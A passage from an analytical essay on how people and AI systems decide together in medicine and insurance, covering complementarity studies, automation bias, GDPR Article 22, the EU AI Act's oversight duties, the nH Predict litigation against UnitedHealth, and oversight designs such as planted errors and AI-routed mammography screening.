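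The result depended on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination did 0.46 standard deviations better than people alone, but when the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. In one set of experiments, the AI was 73% accurate both at identifying birds and at detecting fake hotel reviews. People alone were 81% accurate on the birds, and people and the AI together reached 90%. On the reviews, people alone were 55% accurate, and together they reached only 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves.

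These experiments mostly predate modern language models. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the exercise for generative AI, using AI agents to find and analyse the studies. Across 420 papers, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. Where experiments had also tested the AI alone, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work. Still, the pattern has held despite a large change in technology. Results were better where people and AI handled different parts of a task, although those experiments may differ from the others in other ways.

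Campagner and colleagues work out exactly what complementarity requires. Suppose that whenever the clinician and the AI agree, their shared answer stands. Then the combination beats the AI only if

right answers kept against wrong advice > wrong answers kept against right advice,

and it beats the clinician only if

wrong answers corrected by right advice > right answers given up for wrong advice.

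A doctor has to be selective about when she follows an AI that is more accurate than she is. With accuracies of 80% and 90% and independent errors, she and the AI disagree about 260 patients in 1,000. The AI is right about 180 of them and she is right about 80. Suppose she keeps 85% of her right answers, which is 68. To do better than the AI alone, she must then keep fewer than 68 of her 180 wrong ones. Her correct AI reliance, the share of those 180 cases in which she switches to the AI's answer, must therefore exceed 62%.

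The table gives percentages for the seven data sets, with the two reliance rates calculated from the published counts.

| Task | Clinician alone | AI alone | Together | Correct AI reliance | Correct self-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76 | 80 | 77 | 16 | 91 |
| ECG | 59 | 70 | 66 | 41 | 86 |
| Endoscopy, bleeding risk | 73 | 83 | 78 | 37 | 85 |
| Endoscopy, small bowel | 78 | 81 | 80 | 34 | 85 |
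| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83 | 80 | 84 | 34 | 78 |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 77 | 73 | 80 | 77 | 64 |
| Spinal X-ray | 79 | 78 | 88 | 81 | 90 |

Complementarity appeared only in the last three rows, where the clinicians were slightly better than the AI. Campagner and colleagues attribute the four failures to a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. The reliance rates suggest a different explanation, that the clinicians lost more by being stubborn than by being deferential. In those four data sets, they kept at least 85% of their right answers when the AI was wrong, but took its advice in at most 41% of the cases where it could have corrected them. The experiments on automation bias would lead one to expect the opposite. Having to commit to an answer first may have made the clinicians stubborn.

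The clinicians may also have had little reason to trust the AI, since five of the seven studies used a simulated one. In the colorectal and spinal studies, which used real tools, clinicians accepted about four-fifths of the corrections they were offered. Two studies are too few to establish that clinicians trust real tools more, and the spinal study had only 288 readings.

A doctor who has just received a new system has a harder problem, because she doesn't know how good it is. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask when she can be sure of doing better with its predictions than without them. Let δ be the weakest link between the AI's predictions and the truth that she considers possible, and γ the strongest link between its errors and her own, both measured as covariances. Let *s* be the share of the variation in her own judgements that is noise.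 In their basic model, she can guarantee an improvement only if

γ < δ × *s*.

If the doctor's errors and the AI's are unrelated or tend to go in opposite directions, any dependable signal from the AI is enough. The more their errors coincide, the better the AI or the worse the doctor must be. Byun and Wilder compared people's forecasts with those of language models and found that the errors tended to coincide. Telling the models to consider factors that others may have missed reduced the overlap but did not reliably remove it.

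### When the AI alone is best

Steyvers and Kumar, in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, give two reasons why complementarity can fail. People may use the AI's advice badly, or they may have nothing to add, because the AI is far more accurate and makes few mistakes they could catch. Training might help people who use the advice badly. In some experiments, people saw the results of many decisions and learned to rely on AI almost as well as they could have. Where people have nothing to add, Steyvers and Kumar think it fair to ask why a person should take part at all, unless there are ethical or legal reasons.

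In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* uses the German word *verschlimmbessern*, which means to make something worse by trying to improve it, to describe what people do to AI systems. It suggests that people underestimate the AI, prefer human judgement, and feel they ought to contribute something. It still opposes removing people, partly because performance would then stay at the AI's level, with no chance of people and AI doing better together. That is a good reason to keep looking for better ways of working together, but a poor one to give a patient whose diagnosis a doctor has just made worse, especially if nobody has shown that the doctor could have improved it.

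If the AI alone is best for some class of cases, letting a doctor overrule it there does patients some harm, and whoever insists on that power should be able to say what patients get in return. But the AI has to be best by the measure that matters. In the worked example, the AI had the highest accuracy, yet the doctor still prevented most of the serious mistakes. The AI also has to be best for that particular class of cases, since software that is more accurate on average can still be less accurate on scarred films. And the doctor may do things that accuracy scores don't measure, such as finding out whether the patient wants treatment. Where the AI meets both conditions and the doctor adds nothing else, the case for letting the AI decide is strong, and the people who chose to rely on it should answer for its mistakes.

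### Decisions without a known right answer

All these measures assume that somebody can eventually tell which answer was right. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that this is impossible for many serious decisions. They describe a hiker at a fork in the trail, in fog, with a storm coming. An AI tool correctly recommends the left path as the shorter one. The hiker takes it, finds no shelter, slips on the wet ground and injures his head. His trust in the tool was well placed, but he may still have decided badly, since he could have waited, turned back or called someone with more experience.

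Their argument relies on a distinction from decision theory. In a *small world*, the possible outcomes are known, and more information could at least in principle reveal their probabilities. In a *large world*, people don't know all the outcomes or options and may not be sure of their own goals. Benk and Sokol claim that calibration makes three assumptions that hold only in small worlds:

- There is a correct answer against which to judge the AI.
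- The standard of judgement stays the same, although talking to an AI may change what a person wants.
- The options and goals are settled before the AI gives its advice.

They add that relying on advice is only one way to cope with uncertainty, and that others include following a rule or taking small steps. A researcher who asks only whether people trusted the AI appropriately has already assumed that delegating was the right strategy. The studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed partly support this criticism. Most gave non-experts tasks with fixed right answers, and the reviewers warn that the same measures may not suit generative AI, whose output often has no single correct version.

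Decision theorists had already answered a similar complaint. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, argue that researchers must give participants a well-defined problem before they can say how far those participants fell short. The ideal of a rational decision-maker provides a known standard for measuring departures, even if it doesn't describe how anyone thinks. Hullman and colleagues accept that their framework isn't meant to judge research that aims to discover what people value. Benk and Sokol reply that this exemption treats the most interesting decisions as fit only for description. They say that Guo and colleagues' framework works only once somebody has settled what the problem is.

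The decision theorists are right about experiments. A researcher who reports that people trusted an AI "too much" should give readers a standard for the right amount, and Benk and Sokol don't offer an alternative to the theorists' standard. They concede that most people would find it absurd to call the injured hiker's choice a success, however sensibly he made it.

Part of their objection also has an easier answer. The hiker's mistake was to treat the shorter path as the better one. Jacovi and colleagues insist that people specify what they trust a tool to do. If the hiker had trusted the tool only to compare distances, he would then have asked about shelter.

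The objection applies more strongly to joint decisions, because there the AI helps determine which options and goals the person considers. Calibration still covers much of this. A biopsy can show whether the smoker has a tumour, and a hospital can count how often the eventual diagnosis was missing from the AI's list of possibilities. But suppose he does have cancer, and he and his doctor discuss with the AI whether he should have surgery that might give him two more years, with several months of them in hospital. Someone can check how accurate the AI's survival figures have been, but no later test will show whether the conversation gave enough weight to his wish to be at home.

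## What the law asks of the person who decides

When a doctor and an AI system reach a diagnosis together, the doctor usually signs it. Her signature matters legally because many rules treat a decision differently if a person made it. But it doesn't show whether she thought for an hour or only glanced at the software's answer. Some laws require only that a qualified person take part, while others require courts and regulators to consider how much the algorithm influenced the decision.

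### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The law firm Bristows explains in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* that this right works as a prohibition in principle, so nobody has to invoke it. An organisation can still automate such a decision if a contract makes this necessary, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the result. Stricter conditions apply to health data.

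The word "solely" has long worried lawyers, according to Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, because an organisation might avoid the prohibition by paying somebody to approve every output. European data protection authorities said in 2018 guidance that a token gesture is not enough, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) then considered a case in which one company produced a score and another acted on it. SCHUFA is a German agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A person known as OQ was refused a loan after a poor score and asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the figure. SCHUFA gave only a general outline and argued that its customers made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision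 if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend, even if a bank employee signs the refusal.

Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal scholars, describes two arguments behind the CJEU's ruling. First, the German court that referred the case had found that a poor score leads to refusal "in almost all cases". Second, counting only the bank's refusal as the decision would leave a gap in protection. People subject to an automated decision have a right to meaningful information about its logic, but SCHUFA would not have to give OQ that information, and the bank probably wouldn't have it. Michalsons, a South African law firm, notes that the CJEU sent the case back to the German court to decide whether national law provides a valid exemption.

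The judgment makes heavy reliance on a score legally important, but how often poor scores lead to refusal is a poor measure of reliance. Suppose that a strict bank and a lenient bank each refuse 95 of every 100 applicants with poor scores. Without the scores, staff at the strict bank would have refused 85 of them because their incomes were too low, while staff at the lenient bank would have refused only 40. The score therefore accounts for 10 refusals at the strict bank and 55 at the lenient one, even though their refusal rates are the same. To distinguish the banks, a court would need to know what staff would have decided without the score. Imai and colleagues could estimate this for the Wisconsin judge because they withheld the risk assessment in randomly chosen cases, but banks rarely run such experiments on their own decisions.

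The judgment is harder to apply to joint decisions than to credit scores. SCHUFA supplied one number, so it was clear what the bank might be relying on. A doctor who discusses the smoker's case with a language model may take 20 suggestions from it, none of them decisive, and reach a diagnosis she would not have reached alone. The judgment doesn't settle whether Article 22 covers such a decision.

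### What overseers must be able to do

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets rules for "high-risk" systems, including many that assess creditworthiness, price health insurance or help decide who receives public benefits. Article 14 requires the provider, meaning the company that develops a system or has it developed, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

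- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, particularly when the system gives information or recommendations for people's decisions
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar

Article 14 is unusual among laws in naming a psychological bias, but awareness of the bias may not be enough to resist it. In the trial by Qazi and colleagues, flawed advice affected even AI-trained physicians. Unlike Laux's proposal for planted errors, Article 14 also doesn't require anyone to measure how many errors an overseer catches. It comes closest to doing so for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match from such a system before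 anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

Article 26 sets out what the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must do. A hospital would have to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It would also have to monitor the system, keep the logs under its control for at least six months and, if the system posed a serious risk, suspend its use and alert the provider. For the uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, deployers must tell people when a system makes or assists with decisions about them.

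Neither article places a duty on the doctor. The provider has to make oversight possible, and the hospital has to choose and equip someone to do it. A hospital that gave her 300 films an hour and no power to delay a report would have trouble claiming it had given her the necessary support and authority. Her ordinary professional duties to the patient still apply alongside the Act.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them with an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which was published on 24 July and took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the new timetable covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which contain both articles. The new start date is 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring,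 according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI embedded in products, according to the trade association Leaseurope. X-ray software would usually fall in the second group because the EU regulates it as a medical device. In December 2026, a European patient can therefore invoke Article 22 of the GDPR but not the oversight duties in the AI Act.

### American rules on insurance denials

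US rules on AI in health insurance focus on who may refuse to pay for care. Many older Americans get their Medicare benefits through private Medicare Advantage plans. Since 2024, federal rules have required these plans to base decisions about medical necessity on the patient's own circumstances, not on an algorithm that ignores them. Medscape's *UHC Accused of Using AI to Skirt Doctor Orders, Deny Claims* adds that a physician or similar professional must review any denial based on medical necessity.

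*Fox v. Bowen*, a 1987 ruling that predates the software now in use, entitled nursing home patients to an individual assessment of their need for daily therapy and forbade denials based on unauthorised blanket rules (cited in Ross and Herman, 2023). The agency that runs Medicare told Ross and Herman, reporters at the health news site STAT, that a plan may use an algorithm to help predict how long a patient will stay, but may not stop paying because of that prediction alone. A qualified clinician must reassess the patient first.

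California has gone further for the insurers it regulates. A state law in force since January 2025 bars AI tools from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another competent professional may do so, and must first consider the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's history. The tool also may not base its output solely on data about groups of patients. This law probably does little for people with Medicare Advantage, because federal standards override most state laws about those plans.

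### The nH Predict dispute

The best-documented dispute about such a tool concerns nH Predict, which naviHealth uses to estimate how long patients will need care after leaving hospital. A case manager enters details such as the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities. The program compares the patient with 6 million others in its database and predicts a length of stay and a discharge date. UnitedHealth Group, which owns the largest US health insurer, bought naviHealth in 2020.

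Ross and Herman begin with Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, whose insurer had hired naviHealth. The algorithm predicted she could leave her nursing home after 16.6 days, and on the 17th day the insurer stopped paying. According to her medical notes, she was in severe pain and could not dress herself or use the toilet without help. Two days before the denial, a naviHealth medical director had cited that estimate while asserting that she no longer qualified for coverage. More than a year later, a federal judge called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative" and ruled that she was owed thousands of dollars.

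A person signed each denial. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes two groups of staff. About 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve care but cannot deny it. About 122 medical directors, all physicians, review the cases coordinators refer to them, and only they can deny care. The company maintains that they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict. Walter's records make it doubtful that they did so in every case, although her denial dates from 2019 and a physician can mention an estimate without basing the decision on it.

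Ross and Herman also obtained internal documents about performance targets. In 2022, naviHealth wanted case managers to keep patients' stays within 3% of the days the algorithm predicted, and in 2023 it tightened this to less than 1%. The target applied to all of a manager's patients together. If the algorithm predicted 100 days in total for ten patients, they could stay for about 101. If one of them needed ten extra days, the other nine would have to leave a combined nine days early. The 2023 target included patients who left quickly for home or hospital, which may have made it easier to meet.

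Former case managers said missing the target exposed them to discipline. One of them, Amber Lynch, lost her job after missing performance goals, including this one, and paperwork deadlines. UnitedHealth disputed that naviHealth used the tool to deny care or rewarded employees for doing so. NaviHealth described the target as one of several measures, based on company-wide data, and said supervisors looked into the reasons when someone missed it. The company said it did not apply the target to any individual patient's care.

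Even if physicians made every denial conscientiously, the algorithm could have influenced who was denied. The reported targets applied to case managers, who assembled the records and decided whether to press for more care. A manager close to the limit had a reason to refer a doubtful case for possible denial instead of approving a longer stay. UnitedHealth also acknowledges that coordinators use nH Predict to help decide when to review a patient's need for care, though it says they use their clinical judgement to make the final choice. The prediction can therefore affect when someone first considers ending payment.

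Some staff doubted that the physicians were an effective check. In 2021, employees complained internally that a physician reviewer kept overturning their recommendations to continue care. A supervisor replied that the reviewer "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A senior manager later told Ross and Herman that the company was unaware of such complaints and trained its reviewers to read every document in a case.

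Patients and their families sued in November 2023. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle. According to the complaint, he paid about $150,000 for care after the insurer stopped paying. In February 2025, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law overrides them (*Memorandum Opinion and Order*, 2025). The remaining two allege breach of contract and breach of the accompanying duty of good faith. They rest on a statement in the insurance documents that the insurer's "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" about care. The patients argue that they overpaid for insurance because they did not get the review they were promised (*Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion*, 2026). On this theory, customers pay partly for human judgement,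 so they lose something when it is missing, even if their requests for coverage deserved to be denied.

HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* explains that the 90% error rate news reports often give for nH Predict comes from the lawsuit and covers only denials that patients challenged. The complaint also alleges that about 0.2% of patients appeal. If both figures are right, about 0.18% of all denials were overturned on appeal, and nobody knows how many of the unchallenged ones were wrong. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. UnitedHealth denies the allegation.

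The parties have since fought over which evidence is relevant. UnitedHealth wanted to confine the case to whether nH Predict replaced physicians in making denials, and objected to handing over material on staff pay, discipline and its internal AI Review Board. In March 2026, the court's *Order* (2026) required it to produce much of this, including documents on how it evaluated and rewarded care coordinators and on whether nH Predict's designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions. The company did not have to produce the source code or underlying data. The judge also cited a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The timing doesn't show which of the changes made that year caused the increase.

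No court has yet decided whether the algorithm replaced the physicians. UnitedHealth again denied the central allegations in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 4 September. The court had not yet allowed the patients to sue on behalf of everyone affected. Its *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the patients until 31 December 2026 to request this and set a trial-ready date of around 6 December 2027. Those dates may have changed, because a *Minute Entry* (2026) from 1 September extended one deadline and required the parties to propose new dates for others.

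### Presence and influence

A person can take part in a decision and have almost no influence on it. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, a lawsuit against another insurer, Cigna, alleges that the company's system let doctors deny claims in batches, at about one per second. If that is true, a doctor took part in every denial but can't have considered any of the claims. The table shows how the rules apply to a qualified person who signs without reading the file.

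| Rule | What it tests | Is an unread signature enough? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | How far the automated output determines the result | No |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Whether the design lets a person understand and overrule the system | Possibly, if the design is sound |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Whether the overseer has competence, training, authority and support | Possibly, if the person has all four |
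| Medicare Advantage rules | Whether a physician reviewed the denial and it reflects the patient's circumstances | No |
| California's insurance law | Whether a qualified professional decided after considering the patient's records | No |
| UnitedHealth's policy wording | Whether clinical staff and physicians made the decision | No court has decided |

Only Article 22, as the CJEU reads it, mainly tests the degree of influence. The two American rules test both presence and influence, because they require a professional and specify what the decision must be based on. The AI Act's articles mostly test whether somebody *could* influence the result, which is easier to check. A regulator can examine a screen or a training record but cannot easily establish what a doctor was thinking when she signed.

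Rules about influence are therefore harder to enforce. An insurer can easily show an inspector the physician's name on each denial. Showing that her judgement made a difference would require knowing how long she spent on each file, how often she departed from the prediction, and whether she did so for the right patients. The Minnesota court has ordered UnitedHealth to hand over evidence about incentives. This evidence is indirect but may be the best available.

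### Green's criticism of oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, thinks that oversight rules can do harm even when everyone obeys them. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies from around the world. Some restrict decisions that are solely automated, some insist that officials keep their discretion, and some require human involvement to be meaningful. His argument has two steps:

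1. People mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them, because they fail to notice an algorithm's errors and often override it wrongly.
2. The policies therefore make flawed algorithms seem safe enough to use, while shifting responsibility from the agencies and vendors who chose and built them to the people who operate them.

The evidence on automation bias supports the first step, though the child maltreatment hotline staff and the Wisconsin judge were partial exceptions. The second step is partly a claim about politics. An agency that wants to use a controversial risk score can answer its critics by promising that an official will always decide. If the score then harms someone, the official is the obvious person to blame, which makes her a moral crumple zone.

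Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that the people overseeing it can do what the agency expects of them. The public would then review this justification, and the agency would need approval to go ahead. Under this approach, which Green calls *institutional oversight*, a person could still review individual cases where there was evidence that this helped.

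His criticism applies most strongly to rules that make a forbidden use lawful once a person is added. Article 22 is such a rule, so it matters a great deal that a token reviewer doesn't count. The criticism applies less to the AI Act, which requires human oversight but also makes providers meet standards for accuracy, data quality and risk management. A provider can't lawfully sell a badly inaccurate high-risk system just because a person will be watching it. The Act also places its oversight duties on providers and deployers, although this may not stop a hospital or the press from blaming the doctor.

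Imperfect oversight rules may still be worth keeping. A patient with unusual circumstances needs someone with the authority to act on them, even if that person misses many of the system's ordinary errors. The smoker's doctor could order a CT scan because of the patient's history, without reading films any better than the software. If the law didn't require anyone to have that authority, a hospital could save money by removing it.

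People can also go to court to enforce a promise of human judgement. Both of the patients' surviving claims against UnitedHealth depend on its statement that clinical staff and physicians make decisions. Because of those claims, a court has ordered the company to disclose how it used the algorithm and how it rewarded the people who worked with it. The statement may still have reassured customers more than it should have, as Green would expect.

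## Arrangements for high-stakes decisions

Green wants agencies to prove that overseers can do their job before relying on them. That requires some idea of what the job takes. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk, and derive four conditions that an effective overseer must meet:

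- *Causal power*: she can change what the system does, or what follows from it.
- *Epistemic access*: she knows enough about the situation, including what might go wrong and what she could do about it.
- *Self-control*: she can choose a course of action and carry it out, which takes attention as well as freedom.
- *Fitting intentions*: she wants to do the job properly.

A doctor lacks causal power if nobody acts on her objections, even if her screen has a "reject" button. She may lack self-control if she is exhausted after a night shift. If her bonus depends on the number of reports she signs, she has a reason not to look for errors.

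According to Sterz and colleagues, the first three conditions also make a person morally responsible. If they are right, a hospital that deprives a doctor of time or information makes her worse at catching errors and makes it less fair to blame her for missing them. People seem to sense this, as *Don't blame me* (2026) found in an experiment involving a drone crash. Overseers without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash than those who had one.

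The conditions don't specify how much power or knowledge is enough, which depends on the setting. They also don't guarantee accountability as Bovens defines it, since a doctor could meet all four without anyone questioning her.

### Judging before seeing the answer

A hospital can require the doctor to record her own diagnosis before she sees the AI's. The evidence that this reduces over-reliance on the AI is mixed. Deciding first helped in the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, but not among people predicting student dropout or classifying heart sounds.

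The case for recording an initial judgement is stronger on grounds of accountability. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that the recorded judgement leaves an audit trail. If the doctor wrote "lung cancer" and later signed "tuberculosis", a tribunal knows that she changed her mind and can ask why. However, every case takes some extra time, and early evidence suggests that people like such systems less. In a joint decision, the record covers only the start of the discussion, so it cannot show how independent her later judgements were.

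### Showing the doctor when to doubt

An AI system can display how sure it is of each answer. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 272 people who predicted whether Californians earned more than $80,000 a year. Most of them received predictions from an AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only the predictions, while others also saw the AI's overall accuracy, its confidence in each prediction, or its accuracy for similar people. Information about the AI's performance improved people's results, and the two case-specific figures helped them tell when to trust it.

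The researchers gave four of the AI's eight errors misleadingly high confidence figures. Someone who rejected every prediction with a low figure would still have accepted those four errors among the 40 predictions. A confidence display can't help people spot errors that it shows with high confidence.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a different kind of warning in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a sequel to their trial of flawed advice. Seventy-two physicians trained in using AI worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in the recommendations for three cases. One group saw only the recommendations, while the other also saw a *nudge*, a cue meant to influence people without restricting their choices. The nudge showed ChatGPT's accuracy on standard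 medical tests and a traffic light for each recommendation.

According to the registry entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, three language models from different companies rated their confidence in ChatGPT's recommendation. One of them was GPT-5.1, which also produced the recommendation. The light was red if the models' average confidence was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green if it was 100%, and orange in between.

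Physicians who saw the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.4 to 13.9, so the benefit could be much smaller. The 7.6-point gain is about half of the 14 points by which flawed advice lowered physicians' scores in the first trial, although the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT. Because the same physicians saw both cues, it is unclear which one helped.

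The planted errors may also have made the light look better than it would in practice. The rating models are likely to detect when someone has altered a sound recommendation, but a mistake that all three models share would get a green light. A doctor who relies on the light is trusting two more systems that she hasn't checked, as well as GPT-5.1's rating of its own advice. The nudge may therefore improve calibration, but it helps her account for a decision only if she rechecks the evidence when the light is red.

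*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice, even though they give the doctor reasons. It also reports that people defer more when an output is harder to verify. Explanations therefore seem most useful when they make checking quicker, which a long, fluent account of tuberculosis doesn't do. If the system instead links its claim about tuberculosis to a particular blood result, the doctor can look up that result in seconds.

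Training can prepare doctors for errors that no display will flag. General training, such as the 20-hour AI course that physicians in the first Qazi trial had taken, is not enough. Training on the particular system looks more promising. Estévez Almenzar (2025), in *Human Reliance on Decision Support Systems in High-Risk Scenarios*, studied people who matched faces or predicted reoffending with a system's help. A brief introduction to how well the system performed improved their calibration and made them rely less on poor systems. The participants were not experts, so doctors may respond differently.

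A hospital could do something similar by showing its doctors 30 films that the software had misread. This would take perhaps an hour per doctor, and the hospital would have to repeat it after major updates. It would help with both trust and accountability, because a doctor who knows that the software tends to misread old scarring can explain why she relied on it for one film and not another.

### Planted errors

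A hospital can test whether doctors catch errors by planting some. Mitchell and colleagues call these *canaries* and suggest that an overseer who misses them should take a break, change tasks or retrain. Suppose a hospital plants 50 errors in a doctor's work over a year and she catches 40. The best estimate of her detection rate, *d* in the earlier formula, is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 89%.

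Planted errors may also keep her alert. In the earlier example, only one check in 63 turned up a mistake. If the hospital planted as many errors as the system made, about one check in 31 would turn one up.

But too many planted errors would make the test misleading, because people search differently when they expect to find something. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening* reports a study of 758 mammograms, half of them showing cancer. In ordinary screening, radiologists had caught 61% of these cancers and cleared 98% of the healthy women. In the study, radiologists working without AI caught 81% but cleared only 67%. With AI support, they caught 75% and cleared 86%. A hospital that tested its doctors on a set full of errors could similarly overestimate how many errors they catch on a normal day.

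Planted errors have other drawbacks. The software must reveal each error before it can affect a patient, and doctors may resent the surveillance, especially if managers use the results to decide their pay. But unlike a signature, planted errors give a forum direct evidence of whether the hospital's oversight works.

### The Swedish mammography trial

Another approach is to route cases by risk, so that people spend more time where they are most needed. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes the largest test of this approach, the Swedish screening trial mentioned earlier. Normally, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, roughly a tenth of the total.

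In *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), radiologists could see the software's risk score from the start, but they read the images before turning on its marks. They had instructions to recall women in the riskiest 1% for further tests, except for obvious false alarms. They could refer difficult cases to a meeting where two radiologists decided together. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone. The software failed to process the examinations of 342 women, who received standard care.

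*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the final results. The table combines them with the workload figures from Hernström and colleagues and the cancer counts from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
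| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers that appeared within about two years | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The AI group needed 44% fewer readings, or about 1.15 per woman instead of 2.07, and screening found a larger share of the cancers in that group. The evidence that using AI prevented later diagnoses is weaker. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but this difference could easily be due to chance. The trial did show, as it was designed to, that the AI group did not do much worse on this measure.

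Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared later. The next screening might have found some of the additional cancers anyway, and a few might never have caused harm. Still, most were small invasive cancers, which are worth finding early.

A radiologist examined every woman's images, and radiologists made every decision about recall. The software's score mainly determined how many radiologists examined the images. The hospital trusted a low score enough to drop the second reader but not the first. If a woman with a score of 4 turns out to have cancer, she can ask the radiologist what the images showed, and ask the people who chose the cut-off why nobody else looked. They can point to the trial. In practice, this arrangement separates trust in the policy from accountability for the case.

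The trial took place in one country, with one AI system, one type of mammography machine and mostly experienced radiologists. It also can't show how much of the benefit came from the routing, the marks or the instruction to recall the riskiest women. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that many Swedish regions have already started using AI this way, so continued monitoring may be the only way to find failures that a trial would miss.

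*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a more cautious alternative from another study, ScreenTrustCAD. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and the AI could send a case to a joint meeting even if neither had found anything suspicious. The radiologists did not need to trust the AI, but the hospital still needed two radiologists to read each woman's mammogram.

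### Flagging or withholding uncertain answers

Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, compare two ways to handle cases in which the AI is unsure. Under *selective abstention*, the person doesn't see the uncertain prediction and decides alone. Under *selective friction*, she sees it with a yellow warning flag. Both depend on a measure of uncertainty called entropy. If the system assigns probability *p* to cancer, the entropy is

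*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*).

Entropy is zero when the system is certain and one when *p* is 50%. With a threshold of 0.72, for example, the hospital would intervene on any film for which the software put the chance of cancer between 20% and 80%.

Software's predictions are often less certain for groups that were rare in its training data. Under abstention, people in those groups would more often get a decision made without AI, which may be slower or less consistent. Sargeant and colleagues examined lending and reoffending predictions under UK law and found that both abstention and friction could be unlawfully discriminatory. They consider friction legally preferable because the person deciding always has the prediction, but they leave open whether it leads to better decisions.

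In diagnosis, abstention makes the doctor think for herself, while friction preserves information that might help the patient. A hospital could combine them by withholding an uncertain prediction only until the doctor has recorded her own view. Neither method catches mistakes the software makes with high confidence.

### Reasons and records

Hospitals often want an explanation when a doctor overrules the software. Sterz and colleagues warn that a doctor who has to file a report after each override may accept a doubtful output to avoid the report. Also asking for reasons when she follows the software would remove this incentive, but explaining her response to every suggestion would take too long.

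If the doctor records her own judgement first, the hospital need only ask her for a reason when she and the AI disagree, whichever side she then takes. With the accuracies used earlier, 80% for the doctor and 90% for the AI, they disagree on 26 patients in 100. At 30 seconds per reason, that is 13 minutes of writing per 100 patients.

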